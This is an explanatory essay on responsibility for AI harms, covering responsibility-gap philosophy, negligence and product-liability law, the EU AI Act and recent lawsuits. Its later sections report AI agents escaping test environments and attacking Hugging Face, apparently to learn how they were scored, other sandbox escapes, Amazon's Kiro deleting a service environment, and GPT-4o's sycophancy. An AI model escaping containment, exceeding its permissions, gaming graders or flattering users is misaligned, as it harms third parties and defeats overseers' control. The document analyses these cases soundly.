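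Submissions rose anyway, to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 per cent more than in September. Doubling in two years means averaging 2.9 per cent growth a month, so growth was, if anything, a little faster than usual.

A limit on how many papers each person may submit does not cap the total, because more people can submit. Suppose 1,000 researchers submit one paper each and ten submit 20 each, for a total of 1,200. A limit of two per person cuts the total to 1,020. If AI then enables another 200 people to submit one paper each, the total rises to 1,220, although nobody has broken the rule. Colleagues may also stay within the limit by dividing up the submission of their joint papers.

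One month is too little evidence to call the limit a failure. Submissions vary with the academic calendar, and October might have been even busier without the limit. The total may also be the wrong measure, because if prolific authors now send only their two best papers, moderators could be reading better work even though there is more of it. To find out, arXiv would have to compare how many thin papers its moderators saw before and after the limit, which is harder than counting submissions.

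By Collingridge's standards the limit was still a sensible decision. arXiv introduced it quickly, can withdraw it just as quickly, and made it easier to change course by describing it as a stopgap. But besides making decisions that are easy to correct, an institution has to try something else when its first attempt falls short.

The case also reveals a weakness in the argument from slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to have time because organisations take years to rearrange their work around a new technology. But arXiv was affected without adopting anything, because individual researchers adopted AI and created extra work for its moderators.

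### Harm that cannot be undone

Correction comes after somebody has been harmed, and some harms are permanent. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that American coal-fired power stations caused an estimated 23,600 deaths from respiratory illness in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after the government tightened controls. The decline was progress, but the controls came too late for the people who had already died. The article also warns that late correction counts as success only if nature does not collapse in the meantime.

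Defenders of correction can reply that they never meant it for everything. Collingridge's advice to avoid decisions that people cannot take in small steps implies strict precautions before an irreversible one. This is a good reply, but it concedes part of the upstream side's argument, because people must sort possible harms in advance by whether anyone could repair them. Sorting them this way is much easier than predicting which harms will occur. A hospital may not know how its software will fail, but it can know that a wrong appointment letter is easier to correct than a wrong dose.

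Publishing an AI model's weights is an unusually clear case of an irreversible decision. The weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once a company publishes them, people can keep copies that the company cannot recall or repair. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did within days when GPT-4o became sycophantic.

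Kapoor and Narayanan counter that withholding weights achieves little, because published models are only months behind the best private ones. They add that wide access helps defenders find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. Publication also reduces dependence on a single supplier, since a hospital, for example, can run the model itself. Collingridge's criteria conflict here, because publication gives users more alternatives but leaves the developer with none.

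The reply shows that secrecy cannot be the only defence, but it doesn't show that publishing is safe. A few months of secrecy may still be valuable if defenders use the time, as the two authors accept. A company that first offers a model through its own website can publish the weights later, once it has seen how people use and misuse the model, but it cannot take the weights back after publishing them. This is a good reason to wait when the possible harm is grave.

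### Whether adaptation can keep up, and who pays

The damage done before a correction depends on how fast the harm grows and how long institutions take to respond. If a harm doubles every two years, as arXiv's submissions did, an institution that takes 18 months to act will face a problem about 1.7 times its original size. If the harm doubles every six months, the problem will be eight times its original size by then, and a remedy designed for the original problem may be useless.

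In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks. That position is harder to maintain now that *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) reports that AI is rapidly becoming integral to running critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against its risks. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* also objects to the reasoning, arguing that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but that this does not establish that they will remain gradual.

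Institutions are slow partly by choice. They can prepare before they know what is coming, much as a fire brigade trains without knowing which house will burn. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to assess a country's vulnerability and resilience to the risks of advanced AI, which would at least show where to start. But few people have worked on such preparation. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* observes that the AI debate offers concrete ideas for building and aligning powerful systems but little on preparing society to absorb them. Without this preparation, slowing a release may be the only way to give institutions the time they need.

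Adaptation also takes money and effort, often from people who never chose the system. arXiv's moderators have more to read. A mathematician with three good papers in October has to hold one back. A school has to pay for better protection against phishing because a model has made phishing cheap. Kapoor and Narayanan list as an advantage of resilience that it "does not impose costs on AI companies", but a school that has to pay instead may see this as more of a problem.

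Their earlier essay begins to answer this by suggesting compensation for people who lose out through automation and a tax on AI companies to support journalism and the arts. The same principle could apply to paying for defences. The school is the right place to install a spam filter because the e-mails arrive there, but that doesn't necessarily mean the school should pay for it.

Some of the money may come from donations. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. That much could pay for many filters. But a donor decides what to fund and can stop at any time, while the school will need protection for as long as the phishing continues.

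## Who answers for harm that nobody intended

Many harms from AI, unlike the phishing e-mails that a school pays for protection against, involve no criminal. The designers of the hospital program did not intend to give Black patients less help, and nobody at OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to encourage impulsive actions. Some philosophers expect that as machines learn more for themselves, they will cause harms for which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

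### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, who imagined the galloping robot dog, gave this argument in 2004. It has four steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for a machine's actions only if they have enough control over those actions.
2. Some machines learn while in use, and so change the rules they act on.
3. Nobody has enough control over what such a machine goes on to do.
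4. It is therefore unjust to hold anybody responsible for it.

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson (2014) explains that Matthias described four kinds of learning system and argued that the original designer loses control of each in a different way. He did not want people to give up such machines, because he thought simpler programs could not do the same work. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007 and concluded that it would be wrong to use them.

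Johnson describes critics who reject the link between responsibility and control. They point to strict liability and to engineers' professional duty to answer for dangerous products. But someone can owe compensation or an explanation without deserving blame.

The claim that nobody has enough control is easier to challenge. The makers of the robot dog cannot control everything it learns, but they can decide whether to let it learn while running around near children. That control may be enough to make them answerable for the injury.

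### Accidents and earlier choices

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that there are no responsibility gaps, which they define as cases where blame is fitting for what a machine or organisation did, but nobody can blame any human being for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to give it, and that people have a reason to do something only if they can do it, so blame cannot be both fitting and impossible to give.

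This depends on how a gap is defined, so it settles less than it seems to. The injured child's parents may still feel that somebody must be to blame and find nobody who is. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that other definitions of a gap can be useful. Their explanation of why some cases look like gaps is more persuasive.

Some of these cases are accidents. If low sun dazzles a careful, sober driver, the crash may be terrible without being anyone's fault. Philosophers sometimes argue that a machine's act must warrant blame because a human adult would deserve blame for the same act. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, and nobody thinks someone must be to blame when a toddler breaks a vase.

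In other cases, somebody is to blame indirectly. A person who sabotages a car may be to blame for the crash even though someone else is driving. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what a machine or organisation does, from enablers, who make its actions possible. Enablers include designers, manufacturers and regulators. In their example, a factory machine injures a worker because managers and safety officers never put crucial safeguards in place. The staff who run the factory have an excuse, but the managers and officers do not. A fully self-driving car has no operator, but if it crashes, its enablers' negligence may be the cause.

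On this view the real problem is a control gap, which exists when an agent's control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, exposing other people to an unacceptable risk. For example, a delivery robot that cannot recognise wheelchairs has a control gap even before it meets one, and its enablers have a duty to close the gap. They could let a remote operator see what the robot sees and stop it, fit a soft bumper and lower its top speed, or keep it off the pavements near hospitals. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also mention turning machines into full moral agents, but this is not practical for a delivery robot.

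None of the practical remedies changes the robot's objective, which may be to deliver parcels quickly and safely. The duty to close control gaps therefore covers much more than the choice of goals, and the city officials who decide where the robot may go share that duty.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go further, claiming that if a machine has a control gap, its enablers must have failed in their duty. That doesn't seem to follow. Suppose the robot's makers tested it carefully, but a new kind of reflective coat turns out to make people invisible to its sensors. The risk is unacceptable, yet perhaps nobody had any reason to suspect it. Whether the makers are to blame depends on what they should have known, and a control gap alone does not show that.

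### What people can decide

Johnson accepts that a responsibility gap could occur, but denies that technology alone could produce one. People would have to deploy machines that nobody understands or controls, and also accept that nobody answers for what those machines do. They could do the first without the second. For example, a city could allow self-driving taxis on condition that the company explains every crash and pays for the damage.

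Johnson adopts a definition of accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The first party may also face consequences. Laws, job descriptions, professional codes and ordinary expectations create these relationships, so people can change them. According to Johnson, a good reason to keep human beings accountable is that it puts pressure on developers to make their machines safe and reliable.

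This works well for explanations and compensation, but less well for blame, which depends on what a person deserves. If a city imprisoned its youngest engineer after every fatal crash, the rule would put pressure on engineers, but the prisoner would not deserve the punishment. Deciding who deserves blame still requires asking who knew of the danger or should have known.

### When ignorance is no excuse

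A person is culpable for not knowing something they ought to have found out. In the late 1980s, a programmer released an experimental worm, a program that copies itself, on the internet. It spread much faster than he expected and soon got out of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that worms were so new then that one writer questioned whether he had been negligent. The same excuse would fail today, because programmers know what worms can do.

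A small mistake about how fast a worm copies itself can have a large effect. If its author starts with one copy and expects the number to double every two hours, but it doubles every hour, there will be 4,096 copies after 12 hours instead of 64. Someone who had never seen a worm might not have thought of this. But the programmer knew that his program would copy itself, and he could have tried it first on a few isolated computers. The newness of worms excuses him more for misjudging the speed than for skipping the trial.

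Developers cannot investigate everything, so they need a way to decide when they must. The possibility of serious harm and warning signs are both reasons to investigate. When expert testers told OpenAI that GPT-4o felt slightly off, the company had a reason to find out why before releasing it.

An investigation should also have some prospect of preventing harm. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a product has a fault that would do £20 million of damage. A test costing £50,000 would catch the fault half the time, early enough to prevent the damage. On average the test prevents £200,000 of damage (0.02 × 0.5 × £20 million), so skipping it would be hard to defend. If the chance of a fault is only 0.1 per cent, the test prevents £10,000 of damage on average, and the £50,000 might do more good elsewhere.

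A company that does not look for warning signs will see few of them, so the duty to investigate has to include getting bad news to someone with the authority to act on it.

People blame a surgeon who has never learned to sterilise instruments, because anyone who takes on that role has a duty to learn such things. A company that sells AI systems to hospitals has taken on a comparable role, so it can be blamed for not knowing that it ought to look for harm. A sceptic might object that blaming the company for this ignorance requires an earlier failure, which in turn requires a still earlier one. But if the chain has to end with somebody who knowingly did wrong, very little ignorance would be culpable, and even the surgeon could escape blame.

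### Many hands

Unintended harm often involves several people who should each have known part of what mattered. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer, gave massive overdoses of radiation to six patients over two years and contributed to the deaths of three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patients' safety, and so failed to notice when the machine was about to give an overdose. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame a single person, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

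Sometimes blame is hard to assign only because outsiders cannot find out who did what. At other times they know who did what, but each person's part was too minor to deserve much blame. This may be true of some people in the Therac-25 case. Large programs nearly always contain errors, so a programmer who made one did something ordinary. But anyone who received reports of the early overdoses had evidence that the machine could harm patients, and had a much stronger duty to investigate than before the first accident.

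An organisation can reduce the problem by giving somebody the job of comparing reports from different departments. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks apply the idea of a control gap to organisations as well as machines, using the example of an organisation that has outgrown its management structure by expanding too fast. If reports go to five departments and nobody compares them, the executives who set up the departments may be more to blame than anyone who works in them.

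A developer and a hospital do not divide a fixed quantity of blame, any more than two lifeguards who ignore a drowning swimmer do. Suppose a patient dies because the developer left out a safety lock and the hospital told its staff to ignore error messages, and either precaution would have saved the patient. The developer could have prevented 100 per cent of the harm, and so could the hospital, which adds up to 200 per cent. If instead each failure would have been fatal by itself, neither could have prevented the death alone, and the total is zero.

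The hospital's conduct can still reduce the developer's fault if it changes what the developer did wrong, for example if the developer had fitted a lock and the hospital removed it. Compensation, unlike blame, has a fixed total. If the family is owed £300,000, whatever the hospital pays reduces what the developer owes. But finding a second culprit does not by itself reduce the first one's blame.

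### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that people sometimes treat blame this way. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to read about an AI that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so they could have given everyone the maximum.

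In the first of five experiments, 50 participants read a story in which Brown asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose hacking on its own. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. The first three rows of the table come from the second experiment, which had about 160 participants and varied how much the AI decided. The last row comes from a later experiment, in which 81 people read a version that included the developer.

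| What happened | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 | – |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 | – |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 | – |
| The user told the AI to hack accounts, and the developer had ignored a warning | 88 | 49 | 78 |

The developer in the last row had found during testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave the developer a good deal of blame but did not blame Brown any less. They also rated the developer as better able to foresee the harm than Brown (81 versus 71).

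The results were different when Brown had asked only for money. Adding a developer who had not tested the AI properly lowered people's ratings of Brown, although in this version he had also gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. In another experiment, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its instructions. Brown's blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had done nothing different. Judgements like these are an unreliable guide to how much blame a person deserves, because that should not depend on how finely somebody describes the machine.

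Participants also blamed the human more than the AI for the same choice. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and Brown chose hacking, Brown received a blame score of 94. The AI had received 74 when it chose hacking.

They judged the developer about equally whether it had ignored its test results or failed to test properly. This fits the idea that failing to find out can be as bad as knowing, although Brown's conduct also differed between the two versions.

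Carro and Lagnado think their results count against a responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible. The evidence is relevant, since Matthias appealed to "our sense of justice" in the passage that Johnson quotes. But the developer was careless in both versions. The experiments would have tested the gap better if they had included a developer who had taken every reasonable precaution.

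Blaming the AI also creates a practical problem, because a court cannot collect damages from a machine. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault before and after they lose the option of blaming the AI. One danger is that they will shift the blame to the nearest human operator, who then becomes what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The paper also cites an earlier study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused, but expected developers to pay more.

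### A theorem about shares

The idea that responsibility comes in shares also underlies a claim that accountability can become mathematically impossible. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, study groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. For example, a trader sets limits for an AI agent, the agent trades, another agent reacts, and the trader changes the limits. They propose four conditions for assigning responsibility for an outcome:

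1. Only those who affected the outcome receive a share.
2. Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
3. At least one person or agent has a share above some minimum.
4. The shares add up to 1.

They measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying how far it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. If the least autonomous agent in the loop scores *A*, on a scale from 0 to 1, they argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *A*. For a loop with *n* members:

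largest possible total of the shares = *n* × (1 − *A*)

With three members and an autonomy of 0.7, each share is at most 0.3, so the total is at most 0.9. The shares are supposed to add up to 1, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The conditions conflict whenever the autonomy *A* is above 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of members.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conditions are doubtful. They assume a fixed sum, and they wrongly equate the probability of a harm with the degree of responsibility for it. Suppose someone fires a shot into a crowd for fun, with a 10 per cent chance of killing anybody, and a stranger dies. Under the conditions, the shooter's share of responsibility can be at most 0.1, because the shooter could foresee the death with a probability of only 0.1. But the share must also be 1 if nobody else affected the outcome. The conditions therefore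 conflict even for one person with a gun, without any AI or loop, and they will conflict for many other rare harms.

The claim about foresight is doubtful too. However autonomous two pricing agents are, a shopkeeper might be nearly certain that they will set high prices without being able to predict the exact prices.

The theorem also leaves out the developer who trained the agents and the manager who connected them, who matter most to the upstream argument. Tibebu and Shemtaga allow only members of the loop to bear responsibility for the outcomes in question, and take the way those members respond to one another as given. But if either the developer or the manager had chosen differently, the outcome might have been different, so both could be causes of it.

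Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. They also acknowledge that running their model on 3,000 artificial groups tests only its internal consistency. Their result is still a useful warning against dividing responsibility strictly by foresight, because doing so can leave some of the responsibility with nobody.

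### Harm without wrongdoers

People may have a duty to do something about a harm even if nobody is to blame for it. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed this idea in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She wrote about structural injustice, in which many people, mostly following accepted rules, together put others at risk of deprivation or domination. Her main example is a single mother who faces homelessness although no landlord, employer or official has done her any particular wrong. A tenant could be in the same position today if every landlord in a town adopted pricing software in good faith.

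Young argued that looking for culprits is not enough in such cases. Everyone whose actions help to maintain the structure shares a responsibility to change it, and they can do so only by acting with others. This responsibility is forward-looking and does not imply guilt. It varies with people's power over the structure, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can act together. In the town with the pricing software, the software company has power over the structure and profits from it, while the tenants have the strongest interest in change and may already have a union.

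This account may excuse the powerful too easily. If the company shares a blameless duty with the tenants, it can promise to do better every year and never be at fault. Young replied that ordinary blame still applies to people who do particular wrongs, and that others may criticise those who neglect the shared duty, though she did not want to blame them for it. In the foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that someone who neglects a forward-looking duty becomes guilty once the time for acting has passed. Her objection seems right. If researchers show the company in January that its software is raising rents, the company has a duty to investigate, and if it has done nothing by December, it is to blame for the delay.

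In *The Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff (2025) puts more emphasis on power. People who use digital services produce the data that AI systems depend on, usually without intending to. Someone who tags friends in holiday photographs, for example, may help train a facial recognition program. This makes users complicit, but Mühlhoff rejects "responsibilisation", which passes a problem on to individual consumers who are expected to change their habits. He also warns against leaving everything to politicians. He argues that users should instead act together as citizens to demand strict regulation of the large technology companies.

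This answers the worry about the powerful better than Young does, because the shared duty is meant to restrain them. It also explains why a reader who clicks on a misleading headline should not take the blame for the whole news feed. That reader would change almost nothing by no longer clicking, but could join thousands of others in a campaign that might change the law.

Mühlhoff is less convincing on how such a movement would begin. He relies on people developing a shared critical attitude, and says he is writing more for sympathetic readers than to win over sceptics. People may also neglect a duty that everyone shares. When a company fails to test its product, its customers know whom to ask and when the test should have happened. A duty to campaign for better rules has no deadline and no one in particular in charge, though the rules themselves could set deadlines and name the people who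 must meet them.

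## How the law treats design choices and foreseeable harm

Some laws that apply to AI already specify who must act and by when. Lawmakers and judges have to decide how much harm a designer should have anticipated in order to write and apply these laws, and several courts and regulators are now considering that question.

### Negligence and defective design

In negligence cases, courts ask whether someone took the care that a reasonable person would have taken. In an English case of 1837, a farmer's haystack caught fire and burned down a neighbour's cottages. The farmer argued that he had used his best judgement in building the stack, but the court held him to the standard of a man of ordinary prudence. Someone who honestly did their best may therefore have to pay damages even if they deserve little moral blame.

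Legal liability also depends a good deal on luck. Nagel's driver, who neglected his brakes, may owe substantial compensation, but only if a child runs into the road.

In most negligence cases, the kind of harm must have been foreseeable. In the *Wagon Mound* case of 1961, a ship's crew had spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and a fire on the water later damaged a wharf. The judges accepted that nobody could reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water, so the ship's operator did not have to pay for the fire damage. Two years later, the House of Lords heard the case of a boy in Edinburgh who had knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The judges found the harm foreseeable enough for liability because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself on an unguarded lamp, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion.

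In product liability, courts judge the product instead of the maker's conduct. A product has a design defect if its design makes every copy unreasonably dangerous. American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Suppose that transferring distressed teenagers from a chatbot to a helpline would cost $2 million and prevent 20 serious injuries each year. That is $100,000 for each injury prevented, and a jury would probably call the alternative reasonable. The answer is less obvious if the change would also cut off thousands of teenagers who find the conversations comforting.

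A system's objective can be part of its design in this sense. A plaintiff who challenges the objective must show that a different choice would have made the product safer, but does not have to show that the engineers intended harm.

### Lawsuits over feeds and chatbots

Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Families and states have therefore sued social media companies over design features such as endless scrolling, notifications and automatic recommendations. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. It awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer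 protection law.

The verdict in Los Angeles can be consistent with the feed experiments, which found small average effects or none, because a few people can be seriously harmed even when the average barely changes. If a feed lowers the well-being of one user in 1,000 by two standard deviations and doesn't affect anyone else, the average falls by 0.002 standard deviations, which none of those experiments could have detected. A jury has to decide about one person, and nobody has run an experiment on what her life would have been like without the apps.

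A chatbot's operator is in a different position because its own model writes the words. One dispute is whether a chatbot is a product or a form of speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue a design claim against Character.AI, whose app offers conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product where the claim concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the question.

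At least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT by November, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The states say that the chatbot hurts children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia, while pretending to be agreeable and compassionate. OpenAI replies that it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them. Florida has also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026).

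If training rewarded agreement, as it did in the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a court could treat the model's agreeableness as a design choice. The plaintiffs would still have to connect it to a particular injury.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, tries to prevent harm by giving companies duties before anybody is hurt. The Act calls the developer a provider. In an example from the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the provider develops a CV-screening program and the bank that uses it is the deployer.

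How the EU AI Act treats a system depends largely on its intended purpose. Article 3 defines this as the use the provider intends, as stated in places such as its instructions and advertising. A company therefore cannot advertise a program for hiring and then avoid the rules on hiring systems by saying in small print that it is for entertainment.

The provider also has to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Suppose the instructions for the CV program tell recruiters to read every application. A recruiter with 2,000 applications and one afternoon will probably read only the ones at the top. The provider can foresee this, so it must include it in the risk assessment.

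For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as recruitment, providers must continue to collect evidence about how the system performs after they have sold it. Deployers must follow the instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and have competent people supervise it. A deployer that gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk takes on the provider's duties. For example, this would apply to a firm that ranked job applicants with a program meant for summarising meetings. Assigning duties to whoever chooses the purpose is close to what the upstream argument recommends, except that this may be a customer.

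The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It classifies the most powerful ones as posing systemic risk, which includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society as a whole that can spread widely. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Lawmakers evidently thought developers could predict effects on society well enough to assess them.

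These duties take effect in stages. Those for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €600 million.

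The duties for high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026. *The accountability vacuum*, by Medsker and Virmani (2026), objects that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus has pushed "meaningful enforcement" to 2027 and 2028. That is true of high-risk systems, since most of these duties now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into products with their own safety rules start in August 2028. The delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

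### Software as a product

A company that breaks the AI Act can be fined, but the fine does not go to the people the company has hurt. Compensation falls under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and states that software is a product, which had long been disputed. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

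Under the old rules, a maker could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. This suited products such as kettles, which do not change after they leave the factory. The new directive removes that defence where the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as the cause was within the maker's control. If a company sells a program in January that calculates insulin doses correctly, and an update in June makes it overestimate them, the company is liable for the June version even though the program was safe when sold.

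When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and the foreseeable effect of other products that people are likely to connect to it. The maker of Matthias's robot dog could not use as a defense that the dog had learned to gallop only after the sale.

A company can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. The relevant time includes the whole period when the product was under the maker's control, not just the date of sale. Available knowledge counts even if the company was unaware of it, so each published experiment on pricing agents or models that learn to please graders makes the defence harder to use for those systems.

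The directive also does not cover most of the economic and social effects of AI. Individuals can claim compensation under it for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, such as a higher rent because landlords' pricing agents avoided a price war, or for discrimination, such as being unfairly rejected for a job by a program. Other laws may help in these cases.

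The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in some other cases, but has withdrawn it.

### Pleading that the machine did it

Medsker and Virmani recount that in 2024 Air Canada argued its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The chatbot had given a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, the wrong information about discounted fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected this defence and awarded Moffatt C$812.

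California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Medsker and Virmani attribute the plea's appeal to two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers call a system autonomous if it works without step-by-step direction, whereas philosophers in Kant's tradition use the word for a being that can govern itself by moral principles. A company that describes a failure as "autonomous behaviour" implies that the machine can be morally responsible for it, though the machine is autonomous only in the engineers' sense.

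AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. For example, if a robot injures a child by galloping, its makers cannot use the fact that it taught itself to gallop as a defense, but they can argue that nobody could have known it would learn to. A responsibility gap depends on this argument about foreseeability, which AB 316 leaves to the courts.

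A company's freedom to blame somebody else also matters. In December 2025, Amazon's programming agent Kiro was fixing a fault in an online service when it deleted and rebuilt the service's working environment, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this user error, because an engineer had given the agent broader permissions than it should have had. Amazon required two people to approve such changes, but had never extended the rule to AI agents. AB 316 would not prevent a company from blaming user error in court, and sometimes that argument would be fair. In this case, the people responsible for the approval rule seem at least as much at fault as the engineer.

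### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest test of these ideas so far arose from a safety evaluation in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the cybersecurity skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents running on the models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face.

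METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation. If so, this was a serious case of a behaviour researchers had already measured in models that follow their graders.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". To support this, the state alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew that its models behaved unpredictably and could take destructive actions to finish a task, and deliberately removed safeguards from models during experiments. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

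These are allegations, and they differ in strength. Of the 80 incidents, only those that OpenAI knew about before the attack, or should have known about, can show that the attack was foreseeable. An incident in May is better evidence. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing code. If OpenAI had discovered this by July, it had a specific warning. If it had not, a court may ask why its monitoring missed the incident, since ignorance is a weak defence when a company should have known.

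Removing safeguards can be reasonable, because developers learn little about the weaknesses a model could find if it refuses every request to look for one. But a car maker that disables the brakes for an experiment needs a closed track, and the case is likely to depend on how well OpenAI contained its agents. OpenAI also chose this containment before the agents did anything, although that choice was not about their objective.

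OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". It also says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Other companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic found that a Claude model had reached three outside organisations during testing, and Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems.

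However, the comparison has a weakness as a defence. In 1932 an American appeal court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The next escape is also easier to foresee if every laboratory knows that agents sometimes escape.

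California is suing OpenAI under a law against unfair competition, which covers misleading statements about safety, and for public nuisance, which covers activities that endanger the community. It has not brought an ordinary negligence claim. It wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from them and pay penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. If each loss of control counted as a violation, 80 of them would bring penalties of at most $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If a court instead counted each person OpenAI misled, the total could be enormous. An order to change its practices may matter more than either sum.

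A coalition of 15 states wants more information from OpenAI about the same attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that a legal nonprofit has sued the company over the attack under California's computer crime law, and that OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

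### Whether the AI Act covers an escape

The European Commission has to deal with an exemption that California does not. Recital 25 of the AI Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) says the Act should respect freedom of science, so its rules should not apply to testing and developing a model before the company puts it into service or on the market. The Commission's guidance likewise says that research before release is "not subject to this regulation".

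In October the Commission's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the questions to leading developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

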